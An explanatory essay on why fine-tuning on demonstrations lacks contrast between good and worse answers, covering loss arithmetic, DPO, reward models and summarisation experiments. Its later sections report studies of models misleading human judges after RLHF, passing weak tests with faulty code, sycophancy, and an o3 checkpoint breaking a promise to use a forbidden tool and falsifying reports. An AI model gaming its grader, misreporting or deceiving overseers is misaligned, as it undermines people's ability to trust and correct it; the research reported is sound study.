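# Fine-Tuning on Demonstrations Alone: The Missing Contrast Between Good and Worse Answers

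## What a single demonstrated answer tells the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains language models by imitation. A developer pairs a set of prompts with responses written by people or a stronger model, then adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce those responses. The starting point is a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model holds a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text. SFT turns such a model into one that answers. The example responses can come from a small group of people. According to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs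 courses on AI safety, OpenAI used 40 screened writers for InstructGPT, an early assistant.

A demonstration pairs a prompt with one response, presented as a good answer. It carries no information about any other response, though most prompts have many good answers and many bad ones, some of which read well. An acceptable alternative is a response that nobody demonstrated but that would have been just as good. A misleading alternative reads like a good answer but leaves the reader with a false belief. An SFT dataset has no labels that distinguish the two. This raises the questions of whether the model gives bad answers because that contrast is missing, and whether imitation narrows its choice among good ones. Both questions are partly empirical, but more of the answer than one might expect follows from the arithmetic of the training objective.

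### From scores to a loss

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities add up to one, so a token can gain probability only if others lose some.

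The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model gives the whole response a probability of 0.36. SFT minimises the negative logarithm of this number:

loss = −log p(response | prompt) = −Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

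For the three-token response, the loss is about 1.02 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). It would be zero if the model were certain to write the response, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. SFT applies maximum likelihood to demonstrations, choosing the model that makes the observed responses most probable.

The formula includes only the tokens of the demonstrated response and weights them equally. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes this as uniform positive credit for every token the demonstrator wrote, so a filler phrase counts as much as the fact on which the answer depends.

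### One training step, worked through

Suppose the prompt is "Why is summer warmer than winter?" To keep the arithmetic short, assume the model has only four possible answers and gives each complete answer a single score. Answer A, the one in the dataset, explains that the Earth's axis is tilted, so sunlight falls more directly in summer. Answer B gives the same explanation in terms of the Sun's height and the length of the day. Answer C makes the common mistake of saying that summer is warmer because the Earth is closer to the Sun. Answer D is incoherent.

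Training changes the scores in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, the negative of the gradient. For this loss, a step of size 1 raises the demonstrated answer's score by one minus its probability and lowers every other answer's score by that answer's own probability. The table shows steps of this size, far larger than any developer would use, so that the movement is visible.

| Answer | Probability before | First change in score | After one step | After two steps |
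|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, demonstrated | 0.40 | +0.60 | 0.605 | 0.724 |
| B, acceptable | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.184 | 0.124 |
| C, misleading | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.136 | 0.096 |
| D, nonsense | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.075 | 0.056 |

The acceptable answer (B) and the misleading one (C) have both become less likely, but B has fallen by more. The ratio of B to C fell from 1.5 to about 1.36 after one step and about 1.29 after two. The calculation doesn't take quality into account, and B lost ground only because it started out more probable. If the model had started with C at 0.30 and B at 0.20, the same step would have raised the ratio of B to C.

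*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gradient as a flow of score between tokens. Each undemonstrated token loses score equal to its own probability, and the demonstrated token gains the total. In the paper's example, "I like coffee", training on "coffee" as the target lowers the score of "tea" along with every other alternative, although "tea" would also fit well.

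Two trained models might both give A a probability of 0.6, but the first puts the remaining 0.4 on B and the second puts it on C. The first always explains the seasons correctly, while the second gives the popular mistake two times in five. The loss on the demonstration is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, for both. As long as the probability of A stays the same, further training on this prompt would not favour one model over the other.

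### What a comparison adds

Now suppose that someone has read B and C and marked B as better. Such a preference pair supports a different loss. Write s(B) and s(C) for the scores of the two answers. The standard pairwise comparison loss is

loss = −log σ(s(B) − s(C)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between zero and one, which represents the probability that a person prefers B. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when B leads by 2, and 2.13 when C leads by 2. So this loss ranks B above C, which the SFT loss could not do. Developers often use this loss to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses to guide further training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the loss to the language model itself. In DPO, a response's score is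 its log-probability under the model minus its log-probability under a fixed reference copy, multiplied by a constant.

In the four-answer example, the pairwise loss can use the model's own scores for B and C. A step of size 1 then raises B's score by 0.4 and lowers C's by 0.4, which moves the ratio of their probabilities from 1.5 to about 3.3. Imitating A had moved it to 1.36. Training that raises some responses relative to others is called contrastive, and it needs a worse answer as well as a good one. The single pair still contains no information about A or D, and because the loss depends only on the difference in scores, two poor answers could serve as well as two good ones.

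Lowering the probability of bad answers can also cause problems. Suppose training only lowered the probability of C, a response marked as wrong. The gradient then reverses: C's score falls by 0.8, and every other answer's score rises by its own probability. After one step, A has risen from 0.40 to about 0.50, while the nonsense answer D has fallen from 0.10 to 0.09, even though it wasn't marked as wrong. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. Probability taken from a rejected answer goes largely to whatever the model already favoured, and the effect is worse when the rejected answer was already unlikely. Negative examples supply information that demonstrations lack, but training on them can still produce poor results.

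The case for wanting them anyway goes back at least to an essay by the language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023), which drew on learning theory. A careless or hostile demonstrator can lead a learner to the wrong rule by leaving out important examples. A learner who can propose answers and be told when they are wrong can guard against this, if the teacher replies truthfully. In the seasons example, a model that only ever sees A never gets the chance to propose C and find out that it is wrong.

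### Many demonstrators, and the difference between common and good

So far the dataset has held one answer. If it holds many answers to the same prompt, the SFT loss starts to separate B from C, because they may appear at different rates. The loss then measures how often people give each answer.

Suppose 100 people explain the seasons, and 50 write A, 20 write B and 30 write C. Averaged over these demonstrations, training changes each answer's score in proportion to the answer's share of the data minus its current probability. The changes stop when the two are equal, so the model settles at probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. Because it matches the demonstrators, it gives the misleading answer more often than the acceptable one.

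The usual measure of how far a model q is from the distribution p of the demonstrators is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it equals the avoidable part of the average SFT loss. In the example, the model that matches the 100 people has an average loss of about 1.03, the lowest possible. A more truthful model, with 0.6 on A, 0.39 on B and 0.01 on C, has an average loss of about 1.83. The difference of 0.80 is its KL divergence from the demonstrators, and maximum likelihood training penalizes all of it.

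Rafailov and colleagues used a similar case to explain why imitation was not enough. They wrote that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Developers reduce this problem by choosing their demonstrators carefully. If none of the demonstrators makes the mistake about the seasons, C disappears from the data and its probability goes towards zero. But then the developers have already done the grading by choosing the demonstrators and checking their work, and the loss trains the model to copy the results.

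### Where the four-answer example is too simple

Treating each answer as a separate option with its own score simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out most of what makes a neural network useful. A real model computes all of its scores, for all prompts, from one shared set of parameters, so a training step that makes one accurate explanation more likely also shifts the scores of other answers to other prompts. If thousands of demonstrations are accurate, the model may learn to be accurate in general and become less likely to give answer C, even on a prompt that no demonstrator saw. It may well be able to do this, because a base model's training data usually includes both the misconception and its correction.

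Ren and Sutherland express this as a formula. The effect of a training step on another input depends on the model's current probabilities for that input, the gap between prediction and target in the training example, and a measure of how similarly the network treats the two inputs. The step has little effect when this similarity is near zero and more when it is large. Some of the effects are unintended, since responses that merely resemble the demonstrated one can also become more likely.

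The two models tie at a loss of 0.51, so this demonstration alone does not determine which one training favors. The result of training depends on the base model and all the other demonstrations as well. The trained model may therefore be able to tell B and C apart even though neither appears in the loss, but that ability has to come from something other than this demonstration.

Generalisation can also go wrong. Goldberg pointed to factual questions whose answers the demonstration writer knows but the model has not learned. Training on such an example may make the model memorise one fact, which does little harm. If it generalises instead, it learns to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the relevant facts, so even true demonstrations can train it to make things up.

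Verma reports a related failure. The project fine-tuned a model on thousands of expert traces of web searching, in which a person read thin results, searched again with a better query and only then answered. The trained model reproduced the look of those traces, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma writes of SFT, "Imitation copies the answer key. It does not learn to grade." The episode is an anecdote without a controlled comparison. It opens a book about reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own attempts and receives a score for each. It does fit the arithmetic, because the traces contained the decision to search again but no example of what goes wrong when one stops too early. Verma also found the imitation stage indispensable, because before it the model produced nothing well-formed enough to score.

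### Two predictions about variety

On whether imitation narrows the choice among good answers, the gradient supports two opposite predictions, depending on what one assumes about the data.

If the step in the table is repeated with a single demonstrated answer, A, the push on A is one minus its probability, so it reaches zero only when A has all of the probability. Li and colleagues considered this a basic flaw of the loss, because nothing in it stops moving probability to A once A is likely enough. They expected SFT to reduce output diversity, meaning how much the responses to one prompt differ, and thought the danger was greatest where fine-tuning data are scarce. *SED-SFT* (2026) makes the same prediction in stronger terms, saying that the loss drives the model along the one labelled path and into mode collapse, where its answers vary less than those of the population it should represent.

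Li and colleagues also developed a remedy. In its simplest form, their method takes score only from the answer the model currently ranks highest, and stops once the demonstrated answer is on top. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the full method beat ordinary SFT by 5 points in chat and 8 points in code generation when the model could make repeated attempts. This is decent evidence that ordinary SFT had been removing something useful. The simple version also shows that a method can preserve variety without suppressing bad answers. In the seasons example, A already ranks highest at 0.40, so the method would change nothing, leaving B at 0.30 and the misleading C at 0.20.

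Varied data leads to the opposite prediction. If 60 per cent of people write A and 40 per cent write B, demonstrations of B lower the model's probability of A, and the average push on that probability is zero when it reaches 0.6. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore argue that SFT has no built-in tendency towards mode collapse, and that enough data from the target population will bring the model's variety to the population's level. They measure variety by the chance that two answers drawn separately for the same prompt are the same, and prove that this chance can differ between the model and the population by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. At a divergence of 0.01, the gap cannot exceed 0.1.

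The two sides are mathematically compatible, since one describes repeated training on a single target and the other describes training on accumulating draws from a population. They disagree about which of these an actual fine-tuning run resembles. When a dataset has one response per prompt, any variety has to carry over from other prompts through the shared parameters, and it is hard to predict how well that works. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of the loss of variety to small, curated datasets, whose dominant patterns the model overfits while it neglects rarer ones. Goldberg found the argument that imitation punishes equally good answers intuitive but never quite believed it, because supervised learning seemed to work very well in practice.

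Experiments on this question often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half of the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. With ten attempts per problem, the first model reaches 99.9 per cent and the second stays at 50. To estimate the figure, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random k of the n include at least one of them:

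pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Three correct answers out of ten give a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@5 of 0.92. The n answers must be independent draws from the model for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

A training method can move pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions. In Verma's reinforcement learning runs, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. But pass@k reflects variety only when it helps the model reach a correct answer. A model that always gives answer A about the seasons, word for word, has a perfect pass@k at every k despite having no output diversity.

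## Reddit summaries: demonstrations compared with human judgements

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure how much is lost by training without comparisons. They trained language models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit, some by imitation alone and others with human comparisons added. The experiment is now old, and its largest model had 13 billion parameters. But later studies treat its sequence of steps as standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its results show why developers did not stop at demonstrations.

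Stiennon and colleagues criticized maximum likelihood for three reasons. First, as in the seasons example, it does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. Second, it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. Third, the model continues only human-written text during training but has to continue its own text in use. An odd phrase early in a summary can then create a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes further errors more likely.

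Only the complaint about failing to distinguish important errors from trivial ones concerns missing contrast. A developer can filter out poor demonstrations, and the build-up of errors depends on whether the model trains on its own text or on text people wrote. The experiment tried to fix all these problems at once, which makes it harder to say what caused the improvement.

### From comparisons to a reward

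Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR", or short summary. They removed duplicates and unsuitable topics, and kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would matter less. That left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. They fine-tuned pretrained models on these summaries and used the resulting supervised models as both the baseline and the starting point for training with feedback.

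The researchers then collected human judgements from about 80 contractors, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. A contractor first wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean, then read the post and chose the better summary. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. The researchers trained the contractors and monitored their work closely. On one set of pairs, contractors agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent.

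The reward model was a copy of the supervised model with an extra output, a single number for the whole summary. The pairwise comparison loss raised this number for chosen summaries relative to rejected ones. The summarising model then trained against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

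Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, and the two π terms are the probabilities of that summary under the model being trained and under the supervised model. Averaged over the first model's summaries, the subtracted term equals β times the KL divergence between the two models. This term discourages the model being trained from producing only one kind of summary, and from producing text unlike anything the contractors had compared.

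With β at 0.05, the penalty was mild. The final model with 6.7 billion parameters had a divergence of 14, so a typical summary was about 1.2 million (e^14) times more probable under it than under the supervised model. The penalty reduced its reward by 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points. In the pairwise formula, a lead of 0.7 corresponds to a 67 per cent chance of winning a comparison.

### What the contractors preferred

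Contractors compared each model's summaries with those the posts' authors had written. A model that perfectly imitated the whole population of Reddit authors would win half of the time. The feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61 per cent of its comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43 per cent. The feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70 per cent.

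Length explains part of this. The contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback models learned to write close to the limit. OpenAI reports that correcting for length lowers the larger model's figure from 70 to 65 per cent. Length accounts for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

Contractors also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave an overall score of 7 to 45 per cent of the larger feedback model's summaries, 20 per cent of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23 per cent of those the Reddit posters wrote themselves. The feedback model also scored higher than the supervised model on news articles, which neither had been trained to summarise, averaging 5.25 against 4.41. A supervised model trained on news summaries averaged 5.40.

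Accuracy is the rating that matters most for misleading answers. Under the instructions, raters could give at most a 5 to a summary that contained anything absent from the post, however small, and a 7 only to a summary with no false statement or misleading implication. The feedback models beat the supervised ones on accuracy and every other rating, but the largest gain was in coverage, which measures how much of the important information a summary includes. The paper plots the accuracy ratings but doesn't give their averages.

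The paper prints full ratings for three Reddit posts, too few for an estimate. In one, a woman forgot to tell her boss about the hours of her other job, so her boss left her off the week's schedule. The supervised model wrote that she had been scheduled for the wrong week and scored 5 for accuracy. The feedback model got the facts right and scored 7. In another, a teenager asked whether three weeks of dates counted as a relationship. The supervised model did little more than repeat the post's title, and scored 7 for accuracy and 2 for coverage. Across the three posts, the supervised model scored 5, 7 and 7 for accuracy and lost more marks for omissions than for errors.

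The contractors' instructions also put accuracy third among the qualities of a good summary, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. This ranking could lead contractors to prefer an inaccurate summary. In one post, a bride-to-be worried that trying on wedding dresses would make her cry about her absent mother. One summary claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses at all, which she had not said. The other was accurate but missed most of the post. Four of seven contractors chose the inaccurate one. Since the project usually collected a single judgement per pair, a case like this would more often than not have taught the reward model to prefer the false summary. The researchers picked the example to illustrate this trade-off, so it doesn't show how common such cases were. OpenAI acknowledged that the feedback models "can still generate inaccurate summaries".

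### How much of the gain came from contrast

There is good evidence that the reward model learned the kind of distinction that demonstrations leave out. The researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which made the story false but left the words much the same, so the test measured almost nothing except whether the model could tell an acceptable summary from a misleading one. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time.

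The supervised model's own probabilities were a much poorer guide to quality. When two summaries were sampled from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, the contractor preferred the one to which the model assigned the higher probability in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The reward model's preference matched the contractor's in 70 per cent, about as often as a second contractor's did. On pairs from the feedback model, the figures fell to 47 per cent for the supervised model's probabilities and 62 per cent for the reward model. Length is again part of the reason. Every extra token lowers a summary's total probability, so the shorter summary had the higher probability about three times in four, while contractors tended to prefer the longer one. Even so, training on demonstrations had not given the model probabilities that could replace a judgement of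 quality.

Contrast may not have produced the whole gain in the headline result, because the two kinds of model differed in other ways. The demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had written, whereas trained contractors spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. The comparisons also included summaries written by the project's own models, so the contractors were correcting mistakes that these models actually made. And reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, which addresses the build-up of errors whatever the source of the reward. Other experiments have since varied this on-policy sampling separately.

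The same paper also tested a simpler method without PPO, which removes at least the reinforcement learning algorithm from the comparison. The researchers drew many summaries from the supervised model, scored them with the reward model and kept the best, without training the summariser any further. The paper states, without showing the data, that contractors liked these about as much as PPO summaries with the same average reward. So the supervised model could already write better summaries than it usually did, but they had to be picked out from the rest.

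The researchers also tried picking summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the author's summary, which favours the candidate most like the demonstration. As they picked from larger sets, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model. The candidates came from the same supervised model, so the reward model's advantage has to come from better selection. This is better evidence for the value of comparisons than the gap between 61 and 43 per cent.

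The comparison still doesn't account for the difference in labour. A fair baseline would be a model fine-tuned on excellent summaries that the contractors were paid to write, for the same number of hours as they spent judging. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left it out because of cost. Contractors who could recognise a better summary than the Reddit author's could perhaps have written one. If so, some of the gain came from better human work rather than from using judgements instead of demonstrations.

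### Optimising against the judge

A reward model is estimated from a limited set of comparisons and is most reliable on text like that in the set. To test how far summaries could be optimised against an earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers with different values of β. With light optimisation, contractors liked the summaries more. With heavier optimisation, the predicted score kept rising but contractors liked the summaries less, and eventually a higher score meant a worse summary. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top one per cent of human-written ones.

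The most heavily optimised summaries were bizarre. A 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics became a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" a hobby, and the summary included a run of question marks and ended with a plea for help. Posts about a landlord who would not repair a fridge and a worker who had lost a job got nearly the same sentence, including the misspellings. Optimising against a reward model can therefore destroy variety far more thoroughly than imitation does in most accounts, and here it destroyed quality too. This could happen because no contractor had ever compared such a sentence with a plain one, so the reward model had no labels marking it as worse.

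Errors like these are easy to spot, and another round of comparisons could correct them. Comparisons help less when the person making them cannot tell which answer is true.

### Errors that the judge cannot see

In the seasons example, a judge who shares the popular misconception will mark answer C as better than answer B, and contrastive training will then make the mistake more common. Better-informed judges can cause the same problem. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that preference scores cover most aspects of quality fairly well but give too little weight to factual accuracy. People also perceived a different number of factual errors in a text depending on how assertive it sounded. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

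*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on people directly. Its before-and-after comparison is useful here because the starting models had learned by imitation alone. One, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on 531 examples of answers with supporting arguments. It had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. The other, a DeepSeek model of the same size, had learned to imitate 2,148 correct programs and had to solve programming problems.

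Wen and colleagues then used PPO for both tasks. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this reward to imitate human checking, after a pilot in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To evaluate the results, 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges did not know which model had produced each answer or program.

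| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. Imitation had also produced misleading answers, and people accepted between 30 and 47 per cent of the wrong answers before the feedback training. But the imitation models' mistakes were easier to catch, because their arguments supported one answer and then the other, or quoted irrelevant evidence. After feedback training, the models produced consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing false evidence. Their faulty programs were harder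 to read and often passed all the judges' tests. One passed all of its judge's tests but only 27 per cent of the full official set. The imitation model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the official set and was easier to recognise as wrong.

As a check, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and people accepted wrong answers far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. The damage seems to come from a reward that only approximates correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

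The question-answering results have a serious problem, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw only the start of it, which in some 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough to determine the answer. Even before feedback training, the imitation model answered "B" 88.5 per cent of the time. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not check it, training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

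Chandna and colleagues reran the set-up that used general chatbot preferences, with a newer Llama model and the full story given to both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer model but removed the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the models failed to learn the task, but it may not be the only reason for the original decline in correctness. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. They also found a milder fault in the programming data, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

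In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers said that not giving the reward model the story was a stand-in for people who have no time to check a long text. This is only partly convincing. The judges in their own study had three minutes with the story, so even a hurried person had more information than the reward model. The size of the effect on questions is therefore poor evidence about ordinary feedback training.

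The dispute still supports the argument that a comparison can pass on only the distinctions the judge is able to make, and the critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. With the story in view, feedback made the model much more accurate than imitation had, but without the story, the same kind of feedback taught it almost nothing about the truth. The programming result also fits, with the caveat about shortened problems, because a reward based on two easy tests produced programs that were good at passing easy tests.

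### Small biases and attention to the grader

Even a small bias in a judge can matter, because optimisation amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. They show that whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the covariance, in the starting model's answers, between agreeing with the user and receiving a high reward. To a first approximation, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than the rest.

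Suppose a user says that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun, and a supervised model agrees in 30 per cent of its answers. Suppose also that the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 points above every correction, which corresponds to winning 62 per cent of comparisons. To find the policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, we multiply the supervised model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescale the results to add up to one. With β at 1, agreement rises from 30 to 41 per cent. With β at 0.25, it rises to 76 per cent, so a modest preference among the judges makes agreement the model's usual answer. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible.

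Developers may also find it hard to notice that their comparisons are unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91 per cent of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that people hold such preferences loosely, though it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. In a separate test with reward models, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels before the reward signal halved, which is reassuring about occasional mistakes. More worryingly, the usual check, how often the reward model picks the preferred answer of a pair, hardly changed as the signal weakened. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which examined Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b after feedback training, reports a systematic shift towards indifference to truth.

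The most recent evidence concerns models that may learn about the grader itself. If a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that tries to please the grader will give the same answers as one that tries to do what developers want, so their rewards will be identical. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on it, so any difference in behaviour must come from how the model uses the belief.

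Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap also widened over the run in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

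Across 14 coding tests, sensitivity to the grader's supposed taste in programming style rose during training, while sensitivity to conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. This is evidence against the explanation that later models simply absorb the documents better. The method was also mostly accurate on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party, though it did poorly on the one trained to please users. The o3 run used grader scores rather than human pairwise comparisons, and the study has no imitation-only version of o3, so it cannot show how strong the tendency was before reinforcement learning.

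Training models to cheat on their tests had a similar effect, though its size varied widely between models. Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model's choice between two equivalent ways of writing a list in code shifted towards the one the grader supposedly preferred. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the average shift rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 afterwards. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

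## Rejected answers that become more likely during imitation

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) measured how imitating preferred answers changes the probability of rejected ones. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people marked the better of two replies in a conversation. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on the chosen replies only. During training, the log-probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the chosen ones, even though the rejected replies were never used as targets.

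Hong and colleagues plot the two curves and describe the size of the effect in words, reporting that the rejected replies ended up about as likely as the chosen ones, and sometimes more likely. They attribute this to the loss, which they say has no penalty for anything outside the demonstration. That is not quite right, because in the seasons example, training on answer A lowered the score of every other answer. An explanation therefore has to show how rejected replies can become more likely under a loss that pushes their scores down.

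### How both can rise at once

A good answer and a bad one can start with the same words, which the seasons example left out. Suppose A reads "Summer is warmer because the Earth's axis is tilted" and the misleading C reads "Summer is warmer because the Earth is closer to the Sun". A base model will often write neither and instead continue with another quiz question. The invented figures below illustrate what training on A might do.

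| | Before training on A | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening, "Summer is warmer because the Earth" | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| A's ending, given the opening | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| C's ending, given the opening | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Answer A as a whole | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Answer C as a whole | 0.01 | 0.08 |

C is now eight times as likely, although no demonstration contained it. The loss lowered C's probability at the point where the two answers diverge, but it raised the probability of their shared opening by much more. The extra probability came from text that doesn't begin like an answer.

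After the two answers diverge, their tokens are predicted from different contexts and no longer compete in the same softmax. But the model uses the same parameters for both, so whatever it learns from A about tone, sentence length or astronomy vocabulary also makes C more likely. The two replies in an HH-RLHF pair answer the same person on the same subject in the same format, so most of what makes one more likely also makes the other more likely.

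A rejected answer can become more likely without becoming more likely relative to the chosen one. In the table, A was twice as likely as C before training and seven times as likely afterwards, even though C's probability also rose. If the endings' probabilities had stayed at 0.40 and 0.20, both answers would have become sixteen times as likely, and A would still be twice as likely as C. The margin, log p(chosen) − log p(rejected), distinguishes these cases.

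In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B on chosen responses from two other preference datasets. Again, both the chosen and rejected responses became more likely. The margin settled near zero under imitation but grew under DPO. The near-zero margin is stronger evidence against imitation than the rise in likelihood, because it suggests that the models learned what answers in the dataset look like but not which of two answers people preferred.

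Annotators had to choose between answers even when both were reasonable, as they were in many pairs, so a rejected response may still be acceptable. Part of the rise in likelihood may be among these acceptable answers, which is welcome if one wants variety. Neither experiment separated acceptable rejected responses from misleading ones.

The models in these measurements are small and old by the standards of 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from counts of bad answers rather than their probabilities. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests whether models giving advice lose sight of what the user wanted to achieve. For OLMo-2 7B, whose developers released a version from each training stage, one type of failure occurred in 52.3 per cent of cases both in the base model and after SFT, but in 13.8 per cent after DPO. Simpler failures to complete the task fell mostly at the SFT stage,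 so imitation removed some bad answers. The paper calls the link with DPO an association, which is fair because the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new loss.

### Which answers rise, and for how long

Ren and Sutherland trained six models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preferred responses from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers. They tracked many more types of response during fine-tuning, measuring the probabilities of 14 types for 500 of the prompts. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes the results at length.

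The probability of the demonstrated response rose throughout training. Paraphrases of it became more likely early on and then less likely, while ungrammatical strings of words became less likely from the start. Ren explains this with two opposing forces. Similarity to the demonstration pulls a response's probability up, while the requirement that probabilities add up to one pushes the probability of everything else down. Both forces act on a paraphrase, but a scrambled sentence has too little in common with the demonstration for the upward pull to be strong. That pull weakens as the model becomes confident in the demonstration, until the downward push is stronger and the paraphrase becomes less likely.

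Hong and colleagues' result may therefore depend on how long the model is trained. If rejected responses follow the same course as paraphrases, their probability will rise early in training and fall later. Longer training would also make acceptable paraphrases less likely, which fits the prediction that repeated training on one target reduces variety.

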